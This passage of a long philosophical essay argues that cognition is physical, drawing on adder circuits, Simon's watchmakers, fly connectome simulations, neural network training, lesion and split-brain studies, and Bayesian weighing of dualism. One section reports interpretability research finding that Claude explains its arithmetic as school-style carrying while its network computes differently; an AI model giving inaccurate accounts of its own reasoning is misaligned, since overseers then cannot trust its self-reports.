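The last carry goes into the eights column, so the answer is 1010, which is 8 + 2 = 10. An engineer can build a full adder from nine NAND ("not and") gates, each made of four transistors. An adder for 64-digit binary numbers needs 64 of these full adders, or 64 × 36 = 2,304 transistors, and each transistor only blocks current or lets it through.

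If Leibniz's visitor walked through an enlarged adder, he would see switches opening and closing, but none that adds. With a wiring diagram, though, he could work out what the circuit will output for any two numbers, and why. He missed the addition because he was looking at the parts one at a time, and addition depends on how they connect. The connections also give the circuit a modest kind of unity, since a carry from the far right can change the digit at the far left.

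Adding is only a small part of cognition, but the same switches can do other things. Two gates connected so that each one's output feeds into the other can stay in whichever of two states a brief pulse last put them in, so together they can store one digit. With enough of this memory, and a way for stored digits to determine which operation comes next, you have a general-purpose computer, which can carry out any procedure that someone can spell out step by step. To explain a capacity such as planning in this way, you would have to find a procedure that produces it.

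### Does a mind slip back in?

Words like "evaluate" and "remember" normally describe what people do, so a critic may suspect that the method works only by assuming that each part already has a little of the mind it was supposed to explain. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker go further and argue that it makes no sense to say that part of a brain remembers or decides. Dennett replies, in a line Figdor quotes, that the parts have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of these capacities.

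The adder suggests more simply that the mental words are abbreviations, and that the explanation is complete once a mechanism has replaced every one of them. John Searle objects in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that voltages count as zeros and ones only for someone who interprets them that way, but the switches open and close whether or not anyone interprets the voltages. For most human abilities, though, nobody has finished replacing the words. For example, citing a "joke evaluator" to explain how you get a joke explains very little until someone describes how the evaluator works.

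Figdor herself criticises the method because she denies that the parts must be stupider than the whole. Planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of their atoms, but this doesn't make astronomy circular. Similarly, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto designed a mathematical model of learning by prediction to apply both to whole animals and to groups of neurons. Such explanations can be informative, but they resemble explaining a proton's charge by the charges of its quarks. To show that mind isn't basic, the explanations must eventually reach something that doesn't predict or remember.

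Dennett later came to think that neurons compete for energy, raw materials and influence, unlike the circuits in a computer, which all get the power they need. He still didn't think neurons were little minds, and remarked that "if individual neurons are conscious then so is athlete's foot". Gesell and De Brigard (2018) argue that this change of view creates a tension in his approach, because dividing a person's abilities into simpler ones may not lead to the same parts as building up from neurons. If they are right, a flow chart of the mind may be a poor guide to the brain, but the brain could still consist entirely of cells that don't think.

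### Skyhooks, cranes and watchmakers

An engineer arranges the parts of an adder. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett discusses how design could arise without an engineer. He contrasts skyhooks, imaginary hooks that hang from the sky without support, with cranes, which stand on the ground and can help build bigger cranes. A review in Public Discourse quotes the definition of a skyhook as "a 'mind first' force or power or process". Dennett's main example of a crane is natural selection. Organisms vary and pass on some of their variations, and those that are better adapted tend to leave more offspring. Useful features therefore accumulate, although nothing in the process foresees them.

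By this definition, a God whose intelligence doesn't come from anything simpler is a skyhook. Calling God a skyhook is not yet an objection, since theists already believe that a mind came first. The reviewer in Public Discourse also replies, following Thomas Aquinas, that God does not compete with natural causes but is the reason they exist. A theist who agrees could accept a purely natural history of human minds. But then human minds would no longer be examples of something fundamental, which Adelstein's argument requires them to be.

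Mitchell, in *Review of Darwin’s Dangerous Idea by Daniel C. Dennett*, points out that we can't tell from Darwin's theory when complexity will increase or how long that will take. Herbert Simon, an economist and another founder of artificial intelligence, had already given part of an answer. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus assembles all 1,000 parts in one go. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so he has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of only ten pieces each.

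Suppose there is a probability p = 0.01 that the telephone rings while either man is adding a piece. Tempus's chance of finishing a watch he has started is 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora's chance of finishing an assembly is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. Simon estimates that Tempus will take about 4,000 times as long per watch, but the exact figure is about half that. To add n pieces in a row without interruption, a watchmaker must on average try to add a piece

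((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

times. For Tempus this comes to about 2.3 million. For Hora it is 10.6 per assembly, or about 1,170 for the whole watch. (Simon compares the work that each man loses when the telephone rings, and so leaves out most of Hora's time, which goes into assemblies that nobody interrupts.) At one piece per second, Hora needs about 20 minutes and Tempus about 27 days.

Simon says we shouldn't take his number seriously as an estimate for evolution, because the assumptions are unrealistic. But stable intermediate stages are an advantage in general. His other example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, he needs about 500.

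In evolution, the equivalent of a click is a partial improvement that helps an organism survive or reproduce. Simon's argument therefore applies to minds only if the early stages of a mind are useful by themselves.

### From bacteria to flies

Living organisms with simple nervous systems, or none, show what a little cognition can do, though they are not our ancestors. The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, about two thousandths of a millimetre long, steers towards food by comparing concentrations over time. It swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction. When food molecules bind to receptors on its surface, a nearby enzyme becomes less active. The cell then produces less of the signal that causes tumbling, so it swims for longer before it tumbles again.

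Meanwhile, a slower reaction attaches chemical tags to the receptors and gradually restores the enzyme's activity. The number of tags reflects how much food there was a few seconds ago, and the tumbling rate depends on how that compares with the amount now. Runs towards food therefore last longer than runs away from it. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland tested the idea on a related species by suddenly mixing the bacteria into a stronger solution of a chemical that attracts them. The concentration was the same everywhere, but for a while the bacteria swam smoothly, as if they were heading towards more of the chemical.

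Biologists can follow a signal from the skin to the muscles in the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 1985, Martin Chalfie and colleagues worked out how the worm responds to a light touch. Touch-sensitive neurons near the head act through a few connecting neurons to start the worm crawling backwards, and those near the tail start it crawling forwards. The team killed particular cells with a laser and watched which response disappeared. In *Reductionism ad absurdum*, Nizami complains that neuroscientists who decode the pulses of neurons are playing the part of a homunculus, because they imply that something in the brain decodes them too. In the worm, at least, the pulses lead to movement without anything having to decode them.

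The worm can also learn. For example, it can learn to avoid salt if it has encountered salt while starving. The wiring diagram that John White and colleagues published in 1986 wasn't enough to predict everything the worm does, because it didn't show how strong the connections are or which ones excite and which inhibit. It also left out chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

Researchers have made more progress with the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this wiring to build a simulation in which every neuron follows the same rule. Its voltage leaks back towards a resting level, and it fires if the voltage reaches a threshold. Each incoming pulse changes the voltage in proportion to the number of connections between the two cells, and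 the chemical the sending neuron uses determines whether the voltage rises or falls. The team adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a connection. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. Roughly nine in ten of the predictions they checked against experiments on real flies were correct, though these mainly concerned feeding and grooming, and the simulated brain cannot learn.

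Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system, left the unknown properties of its cells adjustable, and trained it to detect motion in films. Its neurons then responded much as real fly neurons had in 26 earlier studies, although the team had not trained it on recordings from flies.

Biologists also understand some of how flies learn. Each side of a fly's brain has a region called the mushroom body, where a smell excites a small fraction of roughly 2,000 cells. If an electric shock follows, other neurons release dopamine there. The dopamine weakens the connections from the recently active cells to neurons that make the fly approach, so the fly is more likely to avoid the smell next time.

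In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka place this kind of learning in a longer series. Many animals can learn to link one simple stimulus with another, or an action with its result. A smaller group, including most vertebrates, some insects and octopuses, has what they call unlimited associative learning. These animals can learn about a new combination of features as a single thing and build on what they already know. For example, a rat that has learned that a light signals food can learn that a tone signals the light. Ginsburg and Jablonka think this ability first appeared in the Cambrian, which began about 540 million years ago. They also take it as a sign of consciousness, but their account of learning doesn't depend on that.

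### Steps that look too large

Even in a series like this, some steps may seem too large to be gradual. Language is probably the hardest case. Chomsky thought it arrived rather suddenly, perhaps as a by-product of a larger brain, and Dennett complained that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had endorsed this view. Mitchell finds the complaint misleading, because Chomsky and Gould may doubt that natural selection explains everything about language without doubting that language has some mechanical explanation.

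A sudden change doesn't need a skyhook. Hora's watch starts to keep time only when he joins the last ten units, which takes him a few seconds. Similarly, a fairly small genetic change could enlarge a brain region or connect abilities that had evolved for other purposes. To rule out a gradual history, a critic would have to show that an ability could not have been assembled from anything useful. Language doesn't look like such an ability, because other animals can learn sounds by imitation, remember sequences and follow another animal's gaze, all of which are useful without grammar.

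Still, nobody has shown in detail how our ancestors came to speak. According to Public Discourse, Dennett himself regarded the origins of both language and life as unsolved. These gaps are only weak evidence that mind is a basic ingredient of the world. Speech and the chemistry of the first cells left no fossils, so we would expect gaps even if every step was natural.

### Networks that learn to add

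Engineers can now produce cognitive abilities without working out the procedure in advance. An artificial neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, combines the results and passes them through further layers. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors. Suppose there is just one weight, w, which starts at 1, and that an input of 2 should give an output of 6. The actual output is 2w = 2. If we measure the error as (6 − 2w)², it is 16, and its slope with respect to w is −4(6 − 2w) = −16. The slope is negative, so a larger w would reduce the error. The training rule is

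new w = old w − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.05, w rises to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. After more steps, w settles near 3. A language model has billions of weights, and during most of its training the error is larger when the model gave less probability to the word that came next in a text. The slope helps in the same way as the clicks of Simon's safe, because it shows separately for each weight which way to adjust it.

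*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the answer, while another works out the last digit exactly. A blog review of the full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, mentions a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. If the first path puts the answer between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It probably learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and learned to do them separately.

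The researchers also traced a simple inference. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the network first represented Dallas as being in Texas and then connected this with Austin. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than observing activity alone, because it shows that the answer depends on the intermediate step. However, Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions.

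Other studies have found different circuits for arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds that several models use separate groups of neurons for different digits of an answer, and that interfering with one group mainly affects that group's digit. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a trained model uses the same circuit to add two numbers whether the problem states them directly or represents them with letters.

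Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how a small language model, Qwen3-4B, handles carrying. They gave it 10,000 problems, each of which involved adding three ten-digit numbers. In the logic circuit, a carry is always exactly 0 or 1. The language model instead seems to represent the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so the quantity passing into the hundreds column is

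14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives a carry of 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. Rounding is less reliable when the quantity is close to a whole number. If the correct quantity is 0.98 and noise in the network pushes it to 1.01, the model carries a 1 when it shouldn't, and the digit is too high by one. Wen and colleagues found that errors tend to occur near whole numbers.

Trained networks can now do far more than sums. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

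People designed these networks and wrote the text they learned from, so a dualist can point out that minds still came first. For that reason, trained networks can't replace the evidence from evolution. But nobody gave Claude its two-path method of adding, and the finished network runs on ordinary chips that do only what physics predicts. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on how it was found, so a machine's proof can be valid even if, as the dualist might add, the machine merely imitates reasoning. If imitation can find proofs as well as real reasoning can, it is hard to see what a non-physical ingredient would contribute to our own reasoning.

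## Does the way brains think count against a basic mind?

Circuits can add, so adding doesn't require a soul, but people might still use one to add. To find out whether they do, we first need to know what we would observe if they did. Chalmers (1990), in *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True*, describes creatures whose thinking happens outside their physical world.

### An empty head

Chalmers imagines programmers who simulate a landscape and run a separate program for the thoughts and decisions of the creatures in it. Many video games work roughly like this, with one part of the software making objects fall and another controlling where the characters go. Eventually the creatures evolve into good physicists. They find that everything around them obeys regular laws and suspect that they do too. But if they looked inside their heads, they would find them empty, and might well conclude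 that they were non-material minds. Chalmers concludes that Descartes's view is less outlandish than people tend to suppose.

The example shows that dualism is coherent, but the creatures' minds are not basic, because a computer in another universe runs them step by step. Even an empty skull would therefore show only that our thinking happens somewhere else. Something simpler could still produce it.

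Melnyk (2007) gives a similar example in *A Case for Physicalism about the Human Mind*. Suppose physiologists had traced the nerves that control our muscles back to the skull, opened it for the first time, and found only blood. Melnyk is a physicalist, but he says they would have had to posit a non-physical mind, because nothing physical in the skull would have been complicated enough to explain what people do.

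If souls did our thinking, we might expect to find less machinery in the brain than our abilities require. We might also expect some nerve cells to fire without a sufficient physical cause, and brain injuries to cause blindness or paralysis without harming reasoning. Descartes expected reasoning to be spared, and told his critic Pierre Gassendi that we use the brain for sensing and imagining but that it is no use for pure understanding.

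### Damage to reasoning

For *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (2025), Mole, Ruffle and colleagues gave two new reasoning tests to 247 patients at a London hospital who had damage on one side of the brain. In 176 of them, at least 70 per cent of the damage was either towards the front of the brain (102 patients) or towards the back (74). The researchers compared these two groups with each other and with 81 healthy people, allowing for age.

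One test had 24 questions about whether a conclusion follows from given statements. For example, if Anna is taller than both Beth and Carol, does it follow that Beth is taller than Carol? It doesn't, because we don't know how Beth compares with Carol. In the other test, people saw a set of coloured numbers and had to choose which of two other sets followed the same abstract rule, such as a steady increase in size.

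Patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people on both tests, and worse than patients with damage at the back of the brain on the second. Damage on the right of the frontal lobes lowered scores on the second test more than damage on the left did. On the first test, the right-sided patients did worse than the left-sided ones only on questions like the one about Beth and Carol, where the facts leave the answer open.

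*Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, which used the same patients, reports that the researchers had excluded anyone with gross problems of perception or language. This makes it harder for someone who agrees with Descartes to argue that the patients couldn't see or understand the questions.

Neuroscientists still disagree about which tissue matters most. Marika Urbanski and colleagues had earlier given a similar matching test to 27 patients with frontal damage, and their results suggested that the left side matters more. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* reports that those whose damage included a region at the very front of the brain did worse than those with damage elsewhere. But whichever side matters more, reasoning depends on brain tissue. Melnyk relies mostly on brain scans, which can show that a region is active while someone reasons but not that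 the reasoning needs it. Lesion studies fill this gap in his argument.

### Drugs and genes

Drugs affect reasoning too. Thomas Pokorny and colleagues gave 25 healthy volunteers 100 micrograms of LSD on one day and a placebo on another. On LSD, the volunteers did worse on tests of working memory and of switching to a new rule. On a third day they took LSD after ketanserin, a drug that blocks one type of receptor for the chemical messenger serotonin, and their scores were roughly normal. This suggests that LSD disturbs these abilities mainly by acting on that receptor.

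In 2013, Patrick Purdon and colleagues slowly increased and then reduced the dose of the anaesthetic propofol in ten volunteers. Every four seconds, the volunteers heard either a click or a word and pressed a button to say which. As the dose rose, they stopped responding to the clicks and later to the words, while the electrical rhythms of their brains changed. As the dose fell, they began responding to the words again before the clicks.

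Alexander argues that thinking stops when the brain is off, because people report no thoughts after anaesthesia, sleep or coma. These reports are weaker evidence than he suggests, since anaesthetics also block memory. In a 2017 study of 260 patients under general anaesthesia, Robert Sanders and colleagues used a cuff to keep the muscle-paralysing drug out of one forearm. Twelve patients squeezed a researcher's hand when asked, so they must have been thinking enough to understand the request. Purdon's study avoids the memory problem because it measured what the volunteers could do at the time.

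Alexander also mentions genes. In 2018, Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared the DNA of about 270,000 people and found 205 regions of the genome associated with scores on intelligence tests. Each region makes only a tiny difference, but the genes involved tend to be especially active in the brain. Genes could affect intelligence by altering nerve cells, but it is hard to see how they could alter a soul directly.

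### Cutting the connection

The two halves of the brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a thick band of nerve fibres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech and the right hand, and it sees the right side of the view. The right half controls the left hand and sees the left side. If a patient with a complete cut sees "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right, the patient says "dog" but may draw a fire with the left hand, and neither half combines the words into "hot dog".

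Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, studied three patients with a complete cut and one, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of the band at the back. In one of five bedside tests, an experimenter held up one to five fingers at the edge of the patient's view and the patient said how many there were. A guess would be right 20 per cent of the time. When the fingers were on the left, the right half of the brain received the image but the left half had to produce the answer. In another test, the experimenter touched a finger on one hand of a blindfolded patient, who had to indicate the matching finger on the other. The researchers diagnosed a disconnection only if a patient did better than chance when one half could do the whole task but no better than chance when the task needed both.

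The three patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut showed disconnections between the hemispheres. BT still had some fibres intact. Because these mostly link visual areas, the researchers expected him to pass only the visual test, but he did well on all the tests. He was first tested almost six years after his surgery, so his brain may have had time to reorganise. Results from one patient also can't establish what each part of the corpus callosum normally does.

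But the results pose a problem for the view that a soul combines what the two halves know. If a single soul received "hot" from one half and "dog" from the other, it could put them together and send the result to the half that speaks. Cutting the corpus callosum would then make little difference. Yet the patients seem to need a physical connection between the halves, and a centimetre of it can be enough. In *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, Brown (2024) also finds split brains hard to reconcile with souls.

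John Eccles, a dualist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on nerve cells, answered that the self is in touch with only the half of the brain that speaks. But the other half can identify an object by touch and is often better at copying patterns with coloured blocks. If it does these things without a soul, at least some cognition doesn't require one.

Not everyone agrees that a split brain contains two minds. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who could indicate whether and where a shape had appeared anywhere in their view, equally well aloud or with either hand. The researchers concluded that consciousness stays undivided. But the same patients couldn't compare a shape on the left with one on the right, so some of their visual processing was divided even if their experience was still unified.

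*Objections to Melnyk's Case for Physicalism* (2007), a reply by dualists, appeals to this sort of unity. When we look at an object, different brain cells respond to its colour, shape and movement, but we see one thing. Neuroscientists are still working out how the brain combines these, and the reply takes their search to confirm that the self appears to be simple. It probably does appear so, but if the unity came from a simple self, it is odd that surgeons can remove some of it.

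### Finding an edge

The evidence so far shows that thinking needs a working brain, which is a little weaker than showing that the brain does the thinking. But for some simple abilities, researchers can follow the calculation itself in the brain.

To find the outline of a thing, an eye needs to notice where light changes. One way is for each light-sensitive unit to subtract the average of its two neighbours from its own reading:

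output = own light − (left neighbour + right neighbour) / 2

For a row of units that are dim on the left and bright on the right, this gives:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | −20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

(The row continues in the same way at both ends.) Only the units next to the edge have an output other than zero.

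A weaker form of this occurs in the horseshoe crab's eye, where each unit partly suppresses its neighbours. In 1959, Floyd Ratliff and Keffer Hartline recorded the signals from one unit while moving the border between a dim and a bright area across the eye. The signal only rose from low to high when they covered all the other units, but when they uncovered them, it also dipped on the dim side of the border and peaked on the bright side.

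David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's brain that fire when the cat sees an edge or bar at a particular angle. They proposed that such a cell adds up signals from earlier cells, each of which responds to a small spot in the cat's view, and that these spots lie along a line. David Ferster and colleagues tested this in 1996 by cooling a patch of the cat's brain so that its cells largely stopped firing. Signals from earlier cells still reached the patch, and they produced the largest voltage at the same angles as before. So the preference for an angle came mainly from how the incoming signals were arranged, with little contribution from other cells in the patch.

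Finding an edge is far simpler than doing philosophy, and nobody can yet trace human reasoning from cell to cell in this way. A dualist could accept these results and say that a soul takes over at some later stage.

### Memories from cardiac arrest

Some cardiac arrest survivors remember thoughts or scenes from when their heart had stopped. If they were thinking clearly without a working brain, most of the evidence above would need another explanation. Sam Parnia and colleagues have run two large studies of these memories.

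The first, published in 2014, covered 2,060 cardiac arrests at 15 hospitals. The researchers interviewed 140 of the 330 survivors, and 55 of them had some sense of awareness during the arrest. Only two remembered seeing and hearing their own resuscitation. The researchers could check one of these two accounts, and it matched what had happened, including the instructions from an automatic defibrillator. They had put pictures on high shelves, facing the ceiling, to test whether patients could see from above, but neither of these two patients had been in a room with a shelf.

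The second study, from 2023, covered 567 cardiac arrests at 25 hospitals in the United States and Britain. Fifty-three patients survived, and the researchers interviewed 28 of them. Eleven of those had memories that suggested consciousness. During resuscitation, a tablet had shown pictures and headphones had repeated the names of three fruits. Nobody identified a picture, and one person identified the fruits.

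One success in 28 is weak evidence of anything, and a person can hear through headphones without leaving the body. The brain can also stay active after the heart stops, because chest compressions push some blood to it. In some patients in the second study, fairly normal brain rhythms appeared 35 to 60 minutes into the resuscitation. Researchers have also recorded brain activity in four dying patients whose ventilators had been removed. Two of them had a surge of fast activity, though nobody knows whether they experienced anything. The memories might also have formed while the brain was shutting down or recovering. A description of a hidden picture from a period when electrodes showed no brain activity would be impressive, but nobody in either study gave one.

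### The brain as a receiver

William James replied to the argument from brain damage in a lecture on immortality published in 1898, before most of the evidence existed. He accepted that thought is a function of the brain, but pointed out that "function" can mean different things. A kettle produces steam, whereas coloured glass only transmits light from elsewhere. Scratching or staining the glass changes the light, but this doesn't prove that the glass made it. Modern versions of this argument usually compare the brain to a radio.

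James was right that the mind's dependence on the brain doesn't settle the matter, but the details of that dependence are hard to fit with the idea that the brain merely transmits the mind. A faulty radio may make a programme crackle or fade, but the programme stays intact at the studio. If a fault left the newsreader's voice clear and removed only the ability to tell whether a conclusion follows, we would start to suspect that the reasoning took place inside the radio.

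In another version, the brain holds back a larger mind. Aldous Huxley, who tried mescaline in 1953, called the brain a "reducing valve". If he was right, we might expect some injuries or drugs to let more of the mind through. Huxley thought mescaline did, and people on LSD often describe their experiences as unusually rich. But Pokorny's volunteers did worse on the tests. The drug may have given them more to experience without helping them think.

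Alexander asks how the brain would work as a receiver for the soul, now that we know it detects edges itself. The eyes would send signals to the brain, which would do the early processing and pass a packet of information to the soul for the hard part. The soul would send another packet back, and the brain would turn it into movements. As researchers learn more, they assign more of the work to the brain, so it becomes difficult to say what the soul does. He compares this to a theory that the liver teleports toxins to an ethereal liver that breaks them down.

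Traffic between the brain and a soul should also be detectable. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. Even if the brain condensed this a thousandfold, the soul would receive 10,000 bits per second from each eye. To reply, the soul would have to make particular nerve cells fire when their other inputs would not have done so. Nobody has seen this happen, although it has not been possible to watch every cell in a living human brain. A model of the fly brain that uses only its wiring and a simple rule for each cell already predicts some of the fly's behaviour well.

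Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes in 1643 how something immaterial could move a body, and physicists often add that this would violate the conservation of energy. A dualist reader of *Theism, Dualism, and Webs of Belief* replied that the many observations of energy being conserved elsewhere don't test dualism, because dualists expect them too. The logic is good, but nerve cells are made of the same kinds of molecules as the rest of the body, and since Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's work on squid in 1952, physiologists have been able to calculate how a nerve fibre fires from the flow of charged atoms through its membrane. The dualist has to say that these cells do something extraordinary only when they are part of a brain with a soul.

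*Objections to Melnyk's Case for Physicalism* gives a reason to think that nerve cells are not the complete cause of our beliefs. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Suppose you want to find the smallest one. You see that 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 and that no smaller number works, so you believe the answer is 6. According to the paper, you believe this because you have grasped these facts. If nerve cells were the complete cause of your belief, it seems that grasping the facts would do nothing.

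But an adding circuit outputs 10 both because of how its switches are connected and because 7 + 3 = 10. The two explanations are compatible, because an engineer connected the switches so that they would follow the arithmetic. If your brain follows the arithmetic in a similar way, then your grasp of the facts affects your answer through your nerve cells. Philosophers still argue about how a brain state comes to be about the number 6, and a full answer would need to explain that. Still, the example doesn't show that something outside the brain worked out the sum.

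### Would brains use a ready-made mind?

Alexander also has a more general argument. In the follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, where he compares a basic mind to a library that a programmer can import, he says that if such a library existed, it would be "terrible coding technique" for brains not to use it. As premises, this becomes:

1. If a ready-made ability to think existed, evolution would have produced brains that use it.
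2. Brains instead build the ability up, neuron by neuron.
3. Therefore no ready-made ability to think exists.

The energy savings would have been large, because a human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest.

The first premise is too strong, because natural selection can only use what it can reach by small, useful steps. No animal communicates by radio or runs on uranium, although both are physically possible. Perhaps a ready-made mind is equally out of reach. But this reply doesn't help most dualists, who think that human beings already have such minds and that these interact with their brains. If evolution, or God, has connected each of us to something that can think by itself, it is puzzling that we also need 86 billion neurons. Melnyk similarly asks why mental states couldn't mostly interact with one another, with the brain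 only passing on signals from the senses and to the muscles.

Swinburne answers by comparing the soul to a light bulb and the brain to its socket. The bulb is a separate thing, but it lights up only when plugged into a working socket. Similarly, he says, the soul functions only when it has a functioning brain, unless God makes it function in some other way. This kind of answer is old. Thomas Aquinas believed that the intellect has no bodily organ, but he knew that injury can stop people thinking. He explained this by saying that we need images from the imagination to think.

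Comparing the brain to a light socket explains well why we stop thinking under anaesthesia. The comparison needs more detail to explain why damage to one part of the brain makes it harder to tell that a question has no definite answer, since a damaged socket doesn't usually remove one colour from the light. The dualist can add laws that connect each mental ability with particular brain tissue, but then every ability the soul has depends on the corresponding tissue.

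A theist may also say that God had reasons to give us bodies. Embodied creatures can help or hurt one another, learn slowly, and need care, and a good God might value a world in which these things happen. These are decent reasons for giving us bodies, but they less obviously explain why our brains do the thinking. Chalmers's simulated creatures have bodies and could help or hurt one another even if their heads were empty, and their programmers could have made them slow learners too.

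### Weighing the evidence

Dualists often say that the close link between mind and brain is what their view predicts, as the same reader of *Theism, Dualism, and Webs of Belief* did. This is true of some kinds of dualism but not others. Suppose, for illustration, that before learning any neuroscience you think there is a 50 per cent chance that cognition is physical, a 30 per cent chance that souls can think by themselves, and a 20 per cent chance that souls need the brain for each step of thinking. You then learn that damage to particular parts of the brain harms reasoning in particular ways.

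| View | Before | Chance of the evidence | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition is physical | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 72% |
| Souls think by themselves | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.5% |
| Souls need the brain for each step | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 27% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.658. The probability of dualism as a whole falls only from 50 per cent to about 28 per cent, but the probability that souls think by themselves falls from 30 per cent to under half of one per cent. If you give the evidence a 10 per cent chance on that view instead of 1 per cent, the view's probability still falls to about 4 per cent.

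Melnyk would start with a higher figure for the first row. Chemistry, growth and metabolism have all turned out to be physical, which many scientists and philosophers didn't expect. As late as 1925, the philosopher C. D. Broad thought that chemistry might not reduce to physics. The dualist reply to Melnyk is that this record is relevant only if we ignore how mental things such as pain and free choice seem different. That objection is reasonable for pain but weaker for cognition, parts of which researchers have already explained physically.

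So the kind of dualism that best fits the evidence is one where human minds can't think without physical help. Adelstein can accept this dualism, but it gives his argument little support. He wants to say that God is an unlimited version of something we already know exists, but if this dualism is right, we know of no minds that think by themselves.

Paul Draper uses the dependence of minds on brains as evidence against theism directly. If naturalism is true and there are minds at all, we would expect them to depend on something physical, since nothing mental exists on its own. If theism is true, at least one mind has no body and came before everything physical, so it would be less surprising if human minds could also manage without brains. Suppose that, given that human minds exist, the chance that they depend on brains is 0.95 if naturalism is true and 0.4 if theism is. Then

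P(dependence | naturalism) / P(dependence | theism) = 0.95 / 0.4 ≈ 2.4

With those numbers, this more than doubles the odds in favour of naturalism. But a theist who finds God's reasons for embodied minds convincing might use 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the ratio would then be only about 1.2.

The theist will also say that the existence of minds favours theism. Suppose minds are eight times as likely if theism is true. The two pieces of evidence together would still favour theism, by 8 / 2.4, or about 3.3 to 1. Draper would reply that the theist should still report both. He complains that people often cite a general fact that supports theism, such as that minds exist, and leave out more specific facts that count against it, such as that these minds depend on brains.

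Michael Tooley gave an earlier, simpler version of this argument. All the minds we know have a physical basis, he argued, so there are probably no minds without one. This version is weaker because we discover other minds mainly by observing bodies, so we might not have noticed disembodied minds even if there were many. Draper's version avoids this problem because it concerns only human minds.

Melnyk says that finding human minds to be non-physical would have raised theism's probability, since we would then know of minds rather like God's. We have found the opposite, so theism doesn't get this boost. But lowering theism's starting probability because minds depend on brains, and then using the same fact again in Draper's argument, would count it twice.

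### From consciousness to cognition

A dualist could grant everything so far about cognition and insist only that experience is not physical. Alexander's fallback argument is that this wouldn't help Adelstein. People start from the mystery of consciousness, suppose that it needs something non-physical, call that thing "mind", and then credit it with thinking because minds think. But if we separate consciousness from thinking, thinking has a physical explanation and the dualist is left only with experience. Removing every limit from experience doesn't produce the ability to design a universe.

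In the follow-up he also says that an unlimited mind should at least be able to add numbers. Calculators, language models and people do this in different ways, but all of them need some procedure, and no procedure is zero bytes long. GPT-5, like a pocket calculator, has no built-in limit to delete, and its abilities extend only as far as OpenAI built them.

Adelstein answers by inferring knowledge of everything from unlimited awareness, a step he admits is his shakiest. He could also say that God doesn't need a procedure for addition, because God doesn't work things out. Aquinas thought that God sees every truth at once and never reasons from one to another. If Aquinas is right, studies of how brains calculate show nothing about how God knows things.

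It is hard to find anything in our own awareness that works like this. Suppose you can clearly see 391 dots scattered over a page. You are aware of every dot, but seeing them doesn't tell you that there are 391, or that they would make 17 rows of 23. You have to count and divide, and for that you need your brain. Perhaps we are directly aware of our own pains and of a few very simple truths. But Adelstein needs an awareness that takes in every truth as directly as we feel a pain, and human consciousness, even if it is non-physical, gives us no example of one.

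## Is thinking of the mind as software itself a form of dualism?

Alexander accuses people who believe in thinking souls of ignoring the machinery that does the thinking. Some critics, who don't believe in souls either, make a similar complaint about people who think a mind is a computer program. A program, like a soul, seems separate from the body it works through.

### The Chinese room

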